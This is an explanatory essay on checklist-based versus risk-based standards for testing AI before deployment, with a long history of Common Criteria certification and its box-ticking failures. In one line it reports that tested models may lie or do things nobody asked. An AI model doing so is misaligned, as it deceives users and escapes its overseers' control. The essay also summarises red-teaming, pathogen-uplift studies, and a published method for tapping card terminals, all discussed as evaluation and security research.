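# Checklist-Based and Risk-Based Standards for Evaluating AI Before Deployment

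## Two ways to write a standard for testing AI before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing and assessment of an AI model or system before it goes into use. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the instructions, tools and safeguards around it in a product. Under a checklist-based standard, evaluators assess every product in a category against the same requirements, written in advance. Under a risk-based standard, they first analyse how the particular system could cause harm, then use that analysis to decide what to test and what result to accept.

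The choice between checklist-based and risk-based standards arose before the debate about AI. Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for evaluating the security of IT products, relies heavily on requirements written once for a whole category of product. People have argued over its merits, and their arguments now recur in the debate about AI.

### Who tests AI models and what the results decide

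Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run in-house evaluations before and after release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess what the model can do, then the measures meant to keep it from doing harm.

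The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes the kinds of test that fit these stages. Before the developer adds safeguards, testers run a maximal capability evaluation to look for the most dangerous thing the model can do. They may train the model further or connect it to tools. The developer uses the result to decide which safeguards to add. In a safeguard evaluation, testers try the model again with the safeguards in place, and the developer considers the result when deciding whether to release the model. Testers repeat this evaluation when the developer retrains the model, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

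The methods vary in how much of the test is set before evaluators see the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can run it on many models and compare the scores. In red-teaming, people attack the model in whatever way looks promising, which makes results harder to compare but can reveal risks that nobody had listed. An uplift study measures how the model affects what people can do. One group gets the AI model, another gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps of a task, such as a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds.

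Several governments have set up institutes that also test models, but their resources differ a good deal. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

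The rest of the field consists of outside evaluators, including nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio. According to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide. They bring specialist knowledge and a different perspective, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. If tests show that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

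Evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and the conditions of a test can change its results. NPR gives the example of SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio narrowed the scope to fit but ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's result is therefore not directly comparable with one from a month of testing.

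Evaluators have no agreed procedure for testing AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions without step-by-step instruction. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped write common guidance for evaluators in 2026, expects agreement on good practice to make evaluations easier to compare.

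### One assistant, assessed twice

Suppose an electricity supplier wants to release a customer-service assistant. The assistant answers questions about bills, agrees payment plans and can change the bank account where the supplier sends refunds.

Under a checklist-based standard for customer-service assistants, the evaluator works through a fixed list of requirements. The assistant must tell users that it is a machine, refuse at least 98% of 500 harmful requests from a common test set, answer at least 90% of 300 general questions correctly, and disclose no personal data in 200 attempts to extract it. The supplier must keep logs for 90 days. An evaluator who knows nothing about electricity can finish in a few days. The assistant refuses 99% of the harmful requests, meets the other requirements and passes. The standard also provides comparability, meaning that if a rival's assistant refuses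 98.2% in the same test, a buyer can compare the two figures directly.

A risk-based evaluator starts from the supplier's business and asks who will talk to the assistant and what could go wrong. A customer who depends on a ventilator at home might report a power cut and be told to wait. A fraudster might talk the assistant into redirecting someone else's refund. A customer in debt might accept a payment plan she cannot afford.

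For the ventilator case, the evaluator writes 1,000 simulated conversations in which customers mention their equipment late, vaguely or with the name misspelt, and requires the assistant to hand every one to a human. If it does, and the conversations are independent and resemble real ones, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of trials). A supplier that receives 2,000 such calls a year could still face up to six failures, and somebody has to judge whether this residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is acceptable. For the refunds, the evaluator may decide that no test would give enough confidence and advise the supplier to take the permission away.

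The fixed list would have caught none of this, but the tailored assessment has weaknesses too. If the evaluator doesn't think of the ventilator, nobody tests for it. Another supplier's evaluator may analyse different harms and run different tests, leaving buyers with no common figure to compare. A supplier that would rather not know about the refund problem also has some freedom to leave it out.

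Checklists also involve risk analysis. A checklist's writers presumably had a typical assistant in mind and asked what might go wrong with it. They did this analysis once for the whole category, whereas a risk-based evaluator does it again for each system. A checklist therefore tends to fail when a product differs from the type its writers imagined. Risk-based evaluation tends to fail when the evaluator lacks the skill, time or will to look for problems.

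### Several meanings of "risk-based" and "checklist"

The term "risk-based" causes much confusion because people also use it for risk tiering. In tiering, a regulator sorts systems into categories of risk and attaches fixed duties to each, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Those duties may amount to an ordinary checklist. Much also depends on whether systems are sorted correctly. CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) described a state report in which some 200 agencies reported no automation around sensitive decisions, despite what the outlet called ample evidence to the contrary. A year later, Johnson wrote for the same outlet that officials had found six high-risk systems in use.

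Others call a standard risk-based because it sets a threshold in advance, meaning a level of capability or risk that triggers a duty or a decision. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. This promise specifies what the developer will do if a model reaches the threshold, but not which tests would show that it has.

A strictly risk-based approach requires someone to work out how a given system could go wrong, which neither tiering nor a threshold does. For example, in 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, outlined a possible standard for AI testing. Because methods change so quickly, NIST proposed a framework to help organisations design suitable tests for specific systems and cases, without detailed prescriptions.

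The term "checklist" is used just as loosely. Strictly, it means a set of requirements on the product, such as the 98% refusal rate above. Many checklists instead contain steps in a procedure, which a team can complete without learning how its system behaves. For example, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a numbered list of criteria for government AI that requires planning for the archiving and destruction of data and recommends mapping the data supply chain.

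Some procedural lists concern the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires test developers to show that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one of the test's tasks, and to read the logs by hand for technical faults that would make a model look weaker than it is. A risk-based evaluator has good reason to follow these rules too, since a broken test is useless under either approach.

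Finally, a list can specify what to report. AEF-1, for example, includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. The answers help readers judge the result, and the evaluator can still choose which tests to run, so objections to fixed product requirements do not necessarily apply to reporting lists.

### The dispute over common requirements

A common list of product requirements makes results comparable and sets a minimum standard for the whole market, even if the list is incomplete. Ciaran Martin, who founded and led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example on a Microsoft podcast. Around 2018, British telecoms companies asked the government to give their voluntary security cooperation a legal basis and to develop the rules with them. Their boards were asking whether the companies had to pay for these security measures and whether competitors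 were paying too, and a common rule would make the answer to both questions yes.

A list also limits what the developer can leave out. The electricity supplier could omit fraud from its own analysis, but it could not omit a test that the standard requires. RAND, a US research organisation, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they aim to strengthen security by enforcing common standards. That finding does not show whether companies became more secure.

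Critics of common lists start from the same commercial pressure. A company that must pass a list will spend its money on passing it. If the supplier can afford either to tune its assistant on the 500 harmful requests or to train staff to take calls from ventilator users, only the tuning will help it pass, so the list draws effort away from a risk it omits. The danger is box-ticking, in which a company meets the letter of a requirement but misses the safety it was meant to ensure. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a review of recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluations, likewise mentions certificates whose assurances "do not survive real-world deployment".

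Developers can train an AI model, deliberately or not, on the questions that evaluators use. Scale AI, which worked with CAISSI on a 600-question chemistry benchmark, kept the questions out of circulation because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as one of its executives explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government institutes, warns that automated grading can also push evaluators towards tests that a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to measure.

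The same guidance allows for a partial compromise. It advises evaluators to always score outputs by the same criteria, but to decide how uniformly to prompt the models based on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do.

Risk analysis can also become box-ticking, since a developer can write a long analysis mainly to satisfy whoever reads it. Martin advised letting standards and testing take an organisation "80, 90% of the way" and then applying judgement to whatever the standard leaves out. This rule of thumb suggests why someone can defend common standards and still complain, as he did, of bad regulation that consists of asking whether a company has done this or that assessment.

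### Microsoft's comparison of eight fields

Other industries have faced the same choice. In December 2024, Microsoft brought together outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. In June 2025, it published *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of their case studies.

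Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict testing before release. Microsoft says these regimes provide strong assurances of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. They often arose after well-documented failures and draw on decades of detailed technical standards, which AI lacks. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where outcomes depend on a changing environment, authorities use tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. Experts from all eight fields agreed that early design choices are hard to undo.

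Genome editing and nanoscience, like AI, each have many uses. Experts in those fields found it difficult to set thresholds in the abstract, because the risks become easier to assess once the technology has a particular use. Amanda Craig Deckard, a Microsoft policy director, pointed out in the company's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the risks of nanoparticles differ widely between consumer electronics, medicines and building materials. This supports analysing each system in context. But she also wanted standard testing methods, partly so that small organisations would not have to invent their own.

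Microsoft has an interest in which standard is adopted because it develops and sells AI and would have to meet that standard. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) see a general tension in companies that create and sell AI also being key players in designing and promoting its evaluation. Microsoft also has a stake in older certification schemes. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, approved Microsoft's GCC High product despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. These interests don't make the case studies wrong, and outside experts wrote them, but Microsoft drew the general lessons itself.

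The study of cybersecurity is the most directly relevant to checklists. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker traces the problem of computer security to the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one computer at roughly the same time and defence and intelligence agencies began to wonder how to protect classified data from ordinary users. Many experts were sure that the solution was to set security standards and test whether systems met them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success". He thinks we may learn a lot from the history of its failures about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

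Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, takes a more favourable view. She argues that cybersecurity "found its footing" by turning good practice into standards that could adapt, and that AI can do the same. The two judgements are closer than they look, because a standard can raise the general level of security and still leave serious gaps. The choice between the approaches depends on whether companies treat a common list as a minimum and keep looking for risks it omits, or stop looking once they have passed.

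## How Common Criteria makes evaluated products comparable

Someone who buys a firewall can't take it apart to see whether it is secure. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory examines the product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and the buyer relies on the certificate. Certificates help a buyer choose between two firewalls only if the laboratories examined both in the same way. Governments have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, and the failings of their first attempt influenced the later ones.

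### From the Orange Book to Common Criteria

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, by Lipner, describes a plan in which manufacturers would build commercial products to meet published criteria and government teams would check whether the products met them. Lipner saw evaluation as a government adviser, reviewing drafts of the Orange Book, and later as a vendor, leading Microsoft's secure development programme.

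The Orange Book sorted products into classes from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design). Each class combined security features with a degree of scrutiny. In class C2, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce mandatory access control, which meant labelling files by level of secrecy and stopping programs from copying secret information anywhere a user with a lower clearance could read it. The plan was for manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then move on to the higher classes.

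Lipner lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, and only 15 were in class B2 or above. Commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls, and the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. The controls were also awkward to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on military email, the system was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by allowing exceptions, but the exceptions undermined the mathematical model that was supposed to guarantee security.

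Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the requirements meant. Class C2 called for access control over "named objects", such as files and programs, but it was unclear whether these included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but others had to apply the text. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand far more design documentation for C2 and B1 than the text seemed to require, and vendors hired people to write it.

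The US scheme was open only to American vendors. Several European countries agreed on their own Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), and Canada wrote criteria too. A company that sold in both North America and Europe had to go through two evaluations. Governments began discussing a common scheme in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC.

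Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, though he thinks the international cooperation that grew out of it may yet change that. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at class C2, and the features it required are common today, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

### One evaluation, step by step

Certifying a router starts with a Protection Profile. NIAP (2023), which runs the US scheme, defines this as a set of security requirements for a category of products, independent of how any one product works. The current profile for routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment is ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025). ND iTC is an international group with members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities.

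The profile describes threats to the device and states assumptions about where it will operate. It then sets functional requirements for what the device does and assurance requirements for the evidence that evaluators need. Many functional requirements leave a detail for the manufacturer to specify. For example, the manufacturer may choose among several protocols or set a time limit below some maximum.

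The manufacturer responds with a Security Target, a document that states which requirements the router meets, records the manufacturer's choices from the menus and explains how the router meets each requirement. Evaluators always work from the Security Target, and Patel emphasises that they examine only its claims.

The Security Target also defines the boundary of the Target of Evaluation, the part of the product that evaluators will examine. For a physical router, this is the whole device. For a virtual router, which is a program that runs in a virtual machine, the manufacturer can include the virtualisation software or leave it outside the boundary. If the manufacturer includes it, the router must be tested on every platform the manufacturer names, unless the manufacturer can show that the platforms are equivalent. Evaluators assume that everything outside the boundary works. For example,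 if a company's central directory checks administrators' passwords, the Security Target can treat the security of that check as an assumption.

An evaluator in an accredited laboratory then unpacks the router and sets it up according to the manufacturer's instructions. The certificate will cover only this setup, called the evaluated configuration. The Common Evaluation Methodology, a companion standard to Common Criteria, divides each assurance requirement into work units that the evaluator must carry out and document. These are general enough for any IT product, so ND iTC (2025) supplies more specific instructions for network devices. The evaluator checks the manufacturer's description of a security function, reads the guidance for administrators and tests the function. The product normally fails if the evaluator can't complete even one activity successfully. In rare cases the laboratory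 may alter or omit an activity, but only if the certification body agrees and the report gives the reason.

The evaluator then carries out a vulnerability analysis, searching public sources for known weaknesses that might affect the router, working out how someone could exploit them and trying to do so. Evaluations against Protection Profiles assume an attacker with only "basic attack potential", which Patel explains as limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Unlike functional tests, the search for unknown flaws cannot follow a script, so the depth of this step depends partly on the evaluator's skill and the time left.

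The laboratory collects its evidence in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends the report to the national scheme, whose validators review the work. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues a certificate and publishes the Security Target and a Certification Report, but buyers never see the technical report. According to Patel, the whole process routinely takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

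### How a threat becomes a test

Administrators often manage a router over the network, and an attacker on the same network may try to read or alter their commands. ND iTC lists this threat as T.UNTRUSTED_COMMUNICATION_CHANNELS. According to the description, attackers may target devices that do not use standard secure protocols, and may exploit badly designed protocols or poor handling of keys. If they succeed, they can read the administrator's traffic and may gain control of the router.

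In a traditional Protection Profile, ND iTC would next write a security objective, such as "the device shall protect its administrators' traffic", and derive requirements from it. ND iTC instead uses a shorter form called Direct Rationale. Under each threat, it lists the requirements that address the threat and explains why they do. It writes objectives only for the device's surroundings, such as the owner keeping the device physically secure.

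For this threat, one of the listed requirements is a secure channel for remote administrators. The manufacturer can provide this channel with IPsec, TLS or SSH. If it chooses SSH, a common protocol for logging in to a machine over a network, the product must also meet requirements from NIAP's *Functional Package for Secure Shell (SSH)* (2024).

The encryption requirement, FCS_SSH_EXT.1.4, lists two options for the manufacturer and ends with the words "and no other mechanisms". Both options use the AES cipher with a 256-bit key in a mode that also detects tampering, but they differ in how the two machines agree to use it. The manufacturer selects one or both and records the choice in its Security Target.

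The evaluator checks that the manufacturer's description names the same methods and that the guidance includes instructions for administrators on restricting SSH connections to them. Then the evaluator connects to the router and records the network traffic while the two machines negotiate. The recording shows every encryption method the router offers. The router fails if it doesn't offer a claimed method or if it offers one that the Security Target doesn't mention.

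The evaluator also sets up a machine that accepts only a method not listed in the Security Target and tries to connect it to the router, which must refuse. If the router can both start and receive SSH connections, the evaluator repeats the tests in both roles.

Under the rule against extra methods, a router that offers an additional encryption method will fail even if cryptographers consider that method sound. Manufacturers deal with this by restricting the device's settings. Cisco's *SSH Algorithms for Common Criteria Certification*, for example, explains how the company's equipment negotiates only algorithms from an allowed list and rejects a connection if the other side offers none of them.

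The strictness makes the result easy to reproduce. Two evaluators who look at the same recording should reach the same verdict, which could hardly be expected when each had to decide what a "named object" was. In Patel's example of what such tests catch, a Security Target claims twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator finds nine on the network. The mismatch is often an honest mistake by someone who copied the claims from an earlier product's documents or wrote them from a specification sheet before the final software was ready.

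The SSH test doesn't establish that the router implements AES correctly. NIAP relies on a separate US programme to validate cryptographic algorithms, so the router's certificate depends partly on certificates from that programme. The manufacturer needs one for each algorithm that the programme covers.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate records that an accredited laboratory used the common methodology to examine one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It doesn't cover features outside the evaluation boundary, other configurations or later versions. Certification also doesn't mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and researchers have found serious flaws in certified products.

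An evaluation against a profile can be narrow, as the router's is. ND iTC's aim is that any device which meets its profile will "behave well" on the network. Evaluators therefore look at how the device protects its own management, logins, records and updates, but not at how it treats other people's traffic passing through it. A firewall certified against this profile alone may be safe to administer, but the certificate doesn't show whether it blocks attacks. Manufacturers need to add another profile or module to have that evaluated.

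ND iTC also assumes that the owner protects the device physically and that its administrators are trustworthy and well trained. The profile therefore doesn't require the device to resist someone who opens the case, and evaluators don't test whether it does.

Another assumption is that administrators regularly install updates. But a certificate covers one fixed version, so an administrator who installs a security patch is no longer running the version that the laboratory examined. Schemes can extend a certificate to minor updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. Patel points out that this procedure is slower than the release of patches, so an owner may have to choose between keeping a router certified and patching a known flaw.

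### Assurance levels and exact conformance

Common Criteria originally relied on Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) to show buyers how thoroughly a product had been examined. The seven levels run from EAL1, at which evaluators mainly test the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level requires more evidence and costs more. India's Common Criteria scheme warns that a higher level means evaluators have verified the security claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

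Products with the same grade can make different security claims. Two firewalls, for example, might both hold EAL4 certificates. The first vendor claims that its firewall filters traffic, protects remote administration and checks the origin of updates. The second claims only that its firewall filters traffic, and assumes that attackers can't reach the management network. Even if both laboratories do careful work and both firewalls deserve their grade, a buyer can't learn about this difference without reading both Security Targets, and few buyers do. At EAL4, the vendor also writes the test plan, and evaluators judge its coverage against the vendor's own specification.

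The United States has replaced EALs with exact conformance. Under this rule, the Security Target must contain the requirements of the relevant Protection Profile, no more and no fewer. In the network profile, the manufacturer must include every mandatory requirement and any that follow from its choices on the menus. It can add only the optional requirements listed in the annex.

So exact conformance still allows products to differ. One router may use SSH for remote administration while another uses TLS. ND iTC also forbids evaluators from testing a menu choice that the manufacturer hasn't claimed. Two certificates against the same profile therefore show that both products meet the same minimum, and that any further claims come from the same menu and passed the same tests. A buyer can compare the products without first working out what each manufacturer meant by a secure router.

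Experience under Common Criteria also pushed schemes in this direction. Lipner recounts that the first evaluations still resembled those under the Orange Book, with long design documents and frequent arguments over interpretation. By 2005 some schemes were questioning whether the process worked. The members eventually decided that examining designs in detail had brought no benefit, and turned to evaluating narrowly defined features with prescribed tests. In 2014 the US scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems, once the Orange Book's main purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

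The official aim also became more modest. The *Vision Statement* of the Common Criteria Management Committee, which governs the international arrangement, called for raising the general level of security in ordinary commercial products without severely affecting their price or availability. The committee wanted technical communities to write shared profiles so that results would be comparable and reproducible. This is a sensible way to improve the average product, but it does less for buyers who face unusual threats.

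That buyer loses the graded depth that EALs offered. A ministry that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service learns only how the router fared against someone with basic skills and equipment. Patel advises commissioning deeper adversarial testing separately. Exact conformance also gives manufacturers less reason to exceed the profile. If a manufacturer builds in a protection that the profile omits, evaluators won't examine it, so the buyer can't use the certificate to tell this router from one that only just passed.

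EALs let readers compare how thoroughly evaluators examined products, while exact conformance lets them compare what the evaluators examined. A scheme could in principle standardize both by setting common requirements at each of several depths. But somebody would have to write and maintain tests for every depth, and manufacturers would have to pay for the deeper evaluations. The Orange Book combined features and scrutiny in a single scale, and hardly anyone bought products rated in its upper half.

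### Recognition across borders

Comparable results allow one country to accept another's certificates, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each market. More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German authority BSI, explains the arrangement's current terms. In September 2014, these terms replaced an arrangement from 2000.

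Members recognise certificates based on collaborative Protection Profiles, which international communities such as ND iTC write. For other products, they recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, along with requirements for how the manufacturer handles flaws. If a German laboratory evaluates such a product at EAL5, the other members need not recognise anything above EAL2.

The Common Criteria Portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* separates collaborative profiles whose test instructions have completed a review from those still awaiting one. Members recognise evaluations against the reviewed profiles. The review makes sense because, if a foreign buyer is to trust an unfamiliar laboratory, the written tests matter as much as the people who run them.

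The 2022 revision of Common Criteria brought more of this practice into the standard itself. It includes exact conformance, and its new Part 4 explains how to write product-specific instructions such as the SSH tests. The transition to this revision is still under way, but the current profile for network devices already follows it.

Europe has built its own scheme, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). The regulation behind it, which Lexaris reproduces, builds on SOG-IS, an older recognition agreement among European governments. The European Commission's *cybersecurity certification framework* describes EUCC as a voluntary scheme that applies throughout the EU. EUCC replaces national schemes, and certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under it since February 2025. The testing company atsec, which sells evaluations and so has an interest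 in the scheme's success, writes in *one year of eucc* that its certification body has started several EUCC projects.

EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how hard evaluators tried to break the product. Common Criteria grades this vulnerability analysis from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. "Substantial" covers the first two grades and "high" the other three (Viou, 2026). Viou thinks this label is easier for buyers to understand than earlier ones because it refers directly to the depth of the analysis. EUCC can also use Protection Profiles, so manufacturers are not always free to choose their own claims.

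Under the European scheme, products also remain subject to monitoring, vulnerability management and disclosure procedures while their certificates are valid, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These procedures give the manufacturer some responsibility for flaws that appear after the laboratory's evaluation, but the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about the product's next version.

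The American and European approaches still differ despite mutual recognition. EAL2 includes only the second grade of vulnerability analysis, so for products without a collaborative profile, countries outside Europe generally need not recognise the additional work behind a "high" certificate. Patel considers it an open question whether the two systems will converge, continue side by side with less and less mutual recognition, or split into regional schemes.

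### A risk analysis frozen into a list

Like any checklist, a Protection Profile is written for a typical product, but it also includes the reasoning behind its requirements. ND iTC's profile names eight threats to network devices, from attackers who pose as administrators to compromised software updates. It makes twelve assumptions, some of them only for special kinds of device, and explains why each threat is connected to particular requirements. For example, it has a rule about encryption methods because someone might listen in on an administrator.

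A Protection Profile can therefore be read as a frozen risk analysis, because the judgement of the threats stays fixed while manufacturers and laboratories apply it. This reading is an interpretation, and "frozen" is not a Common Criteria term, but the profile's rules support it. A manufacturer can choose between SSH and TLS but can't rewrite the threats or assumptions. It can omit only those that ND iTC marks as relevant to another kind of device.

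If a hospital installs its router in a cupboard off a public corridor, the assumption of physical protection is doubtful, and a visitor may be a more likely attacker than a stranger on the internet. The evaluator has no reason to consider this, and neither does the manufacturer, who may sell the same router to a bank with a locked server room. The hospital has to read the assumptions, notice that this one may not hold, and fix the problem. A risk-based evaluation of the hospital's network would begin with the router's location.

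The frozen analysis is also less complete than a full risk assessment. ND iTC describes each threat and the measures against it, but it can't estimate how likely an attack is on a particular buyer or how much damage it would do, because the same profile has to serve both a small office and a national telephone network. Nobody in the evaluation decides whether the residual risk is acceptable for either buyer.

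A manufacturer that writes a Security Target without a Protection Profile analyzes the threats to its product itself. In this respect, the older practice with EALs is closer to a risk-based approach than exact conformance is. The manufacturer's analysis can fit the product better, but the manufacturer has a reason to choose threats that its product already handles. Under exact conformance, competitors, governments and laboratories all have a say in which threats are chosen, but the analysis is less specific to the product.

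The group can change its requirements only by publishing a new version. ND iTC issued version 1.0 of the network profile in February 2015 and version 4.0 in November 2025, with a gap of more than three years between releases in 2020 and 2023. A revision can change which products pass. The 2023 edition of NIAP's SSH requirements allowed encryption with 128-bit keys, but the December 2024 edition permits only 256-bit keys, so the same router could pass under the first and fail under the second if it relied on the shorter keys.

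Before comparing two products, buyers need to check which version of a protection profile each was certified against. They also depend on the committee that writes the profile to revise it before the threats change too much. For router logins, a committee can usually keep up, because administrators have used encrypted connections for decades and the ways to attack those connections change slowly.

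## Why certification against a list can become box-ticking

Even an up-to-date profile does little for buyers if evaluators apply it carelessly. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer hires the evaluators. The manufacturer needs a certificate to sell its product, while the buyer needs the product to be secure and can't easily tell whether it is. Critics attribute much of the box-ticking to this difference, though some of it would remain even if everyone involved were honest.

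### Who pays the laboratory and who bears the loss

In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria explain the need for certification with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but at that price the owners of good cars won't sell. That leaves only lemons for sale, and the price falls towards $1,000. An inspector whom buyers trust can prevent this.

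Buyers of security products face the same problem. The government engineers who evaluated products against the Orange Book had good reason to be strict, because the government meant to use the products. But an evaluation often took two or three years, and the products that passed lagged behind the market. European governments then let vendors choose and pay commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, and Common Criteria kept this arrangement. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, calls the arrangement a "pernicious innovation", because vendors began to shop for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest.

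The founders of Common Criteria foresaw the danger of box-ticking, so the national authority reviews each report and can take away a careless laboratory's licence. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. The threat can deter carelessness even if it is never carried out, but governments may also fail to act because doing so would harm their own interests. Anderson and Fuloria give an example from the late 1990s, when Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how lorries are driven, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could have challenged the result only by casting doubt on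 its own scheme, so it gave way.

A certificate can also help a company avoid liability for a security failure. Suppose a bank buys certified payment terminals and a thief uses one to rob a customer. The bank can tell the court that it followed industry standards, and the certificate supports this defence whether or not the terminal was secure. Anderson calls the certifier in such a case a "liability shield". The bank then has little reason to ask for more than a certificate, and the manufacturer has little incentive to do more than the testing laboratory requires.

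A certificate is informative to buyers only if makers of bad products find it harder to get than makers of good ones do. The privacy seal TRUSTe, which websites could buy, didn't meet this condition. Moore's *Economics* cites a study by Ben Edelman in which 5.4% of the sites with the seal were distributing spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. Common Criteria costs far more than a web seal, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But even with a high fee, only the tests can separate good products from bad ones.

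Exact conformance stops vendors from choosing their own claims, but they can still try to influence the list. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock should resist picking but did not mention bumping, which opens locks with a cut-down key and a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open with such techniques. Anderson and Fuloria say the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could handle. Anderson makes the same charge against the collaborative profiles in Common Criteria. He thinks vendors outside Europe have captured them, and cites fax machines that can earn a certificate without encrypting faxes.

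Anderson wrote or co-wrote most of this criticism, and it contains more cases than figures. It makes a good argument that laboratories are under pressure to be lenient, but it doesn't measure how often they give in.

### The case of the PIN entry device

In the British Chip and PIN system, a customer puts a bank card into a merchant's PIN entry device and types the PIN. The merchant buys the device from a list that the banks approve, although it is meant to protect the cardholder. British banks had issued cheaper cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN, so it travelled between the device and the card in readable form, as did the card's details, including a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. Anyone who tapped this connection could make a fake card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted the strip.

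A Protection Profile from the banking industry already required a device to detect an added tap "with a high probability" or to respond automatically. Visa had separate rules, which a manufacturer could meet by showing, for example, that planting a bug would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two widely used card terminals online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. The Ingenico had a switch that was released when the case was opened, a fine mesh in the circuit board that could detect drilling, and a hard compound over the processor. But the researchers could push a bent paperclip through a hole in the rear compartment for optional cards and reach the line that carried the payment card's data. The tap left no marks on the outside, and a small recorder would fit in the compartment. On the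 Dione they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, they tapped a terminal from a London shop and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

Most of the individual protections worked as intended. An industry insider told the researchers that the modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole. The core specifications of the payment system ran to 726 pages, plus another 2,126 on testing. The researchers found no single document where a designer could learn what each part had to protect. With requirements written this way, a team can check each component without ever following the PIN through the whole system.

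Nobody had certified the Ingenico device under Common Criteria, although Patel describes it as certified and critics often cite it as a Common Criteria failure. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson explain in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS, the banks' trade association, had approved it as "Common Criteria evaluated" based on a secret report from a laboratory that APACS refused to name. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then ran the national scheme, did not know of the device. The researchers warned the manufacturers, APACS, Visa and GCHQ in November 2007, but APACS declined to revoke its approval and the devices stayed in use.

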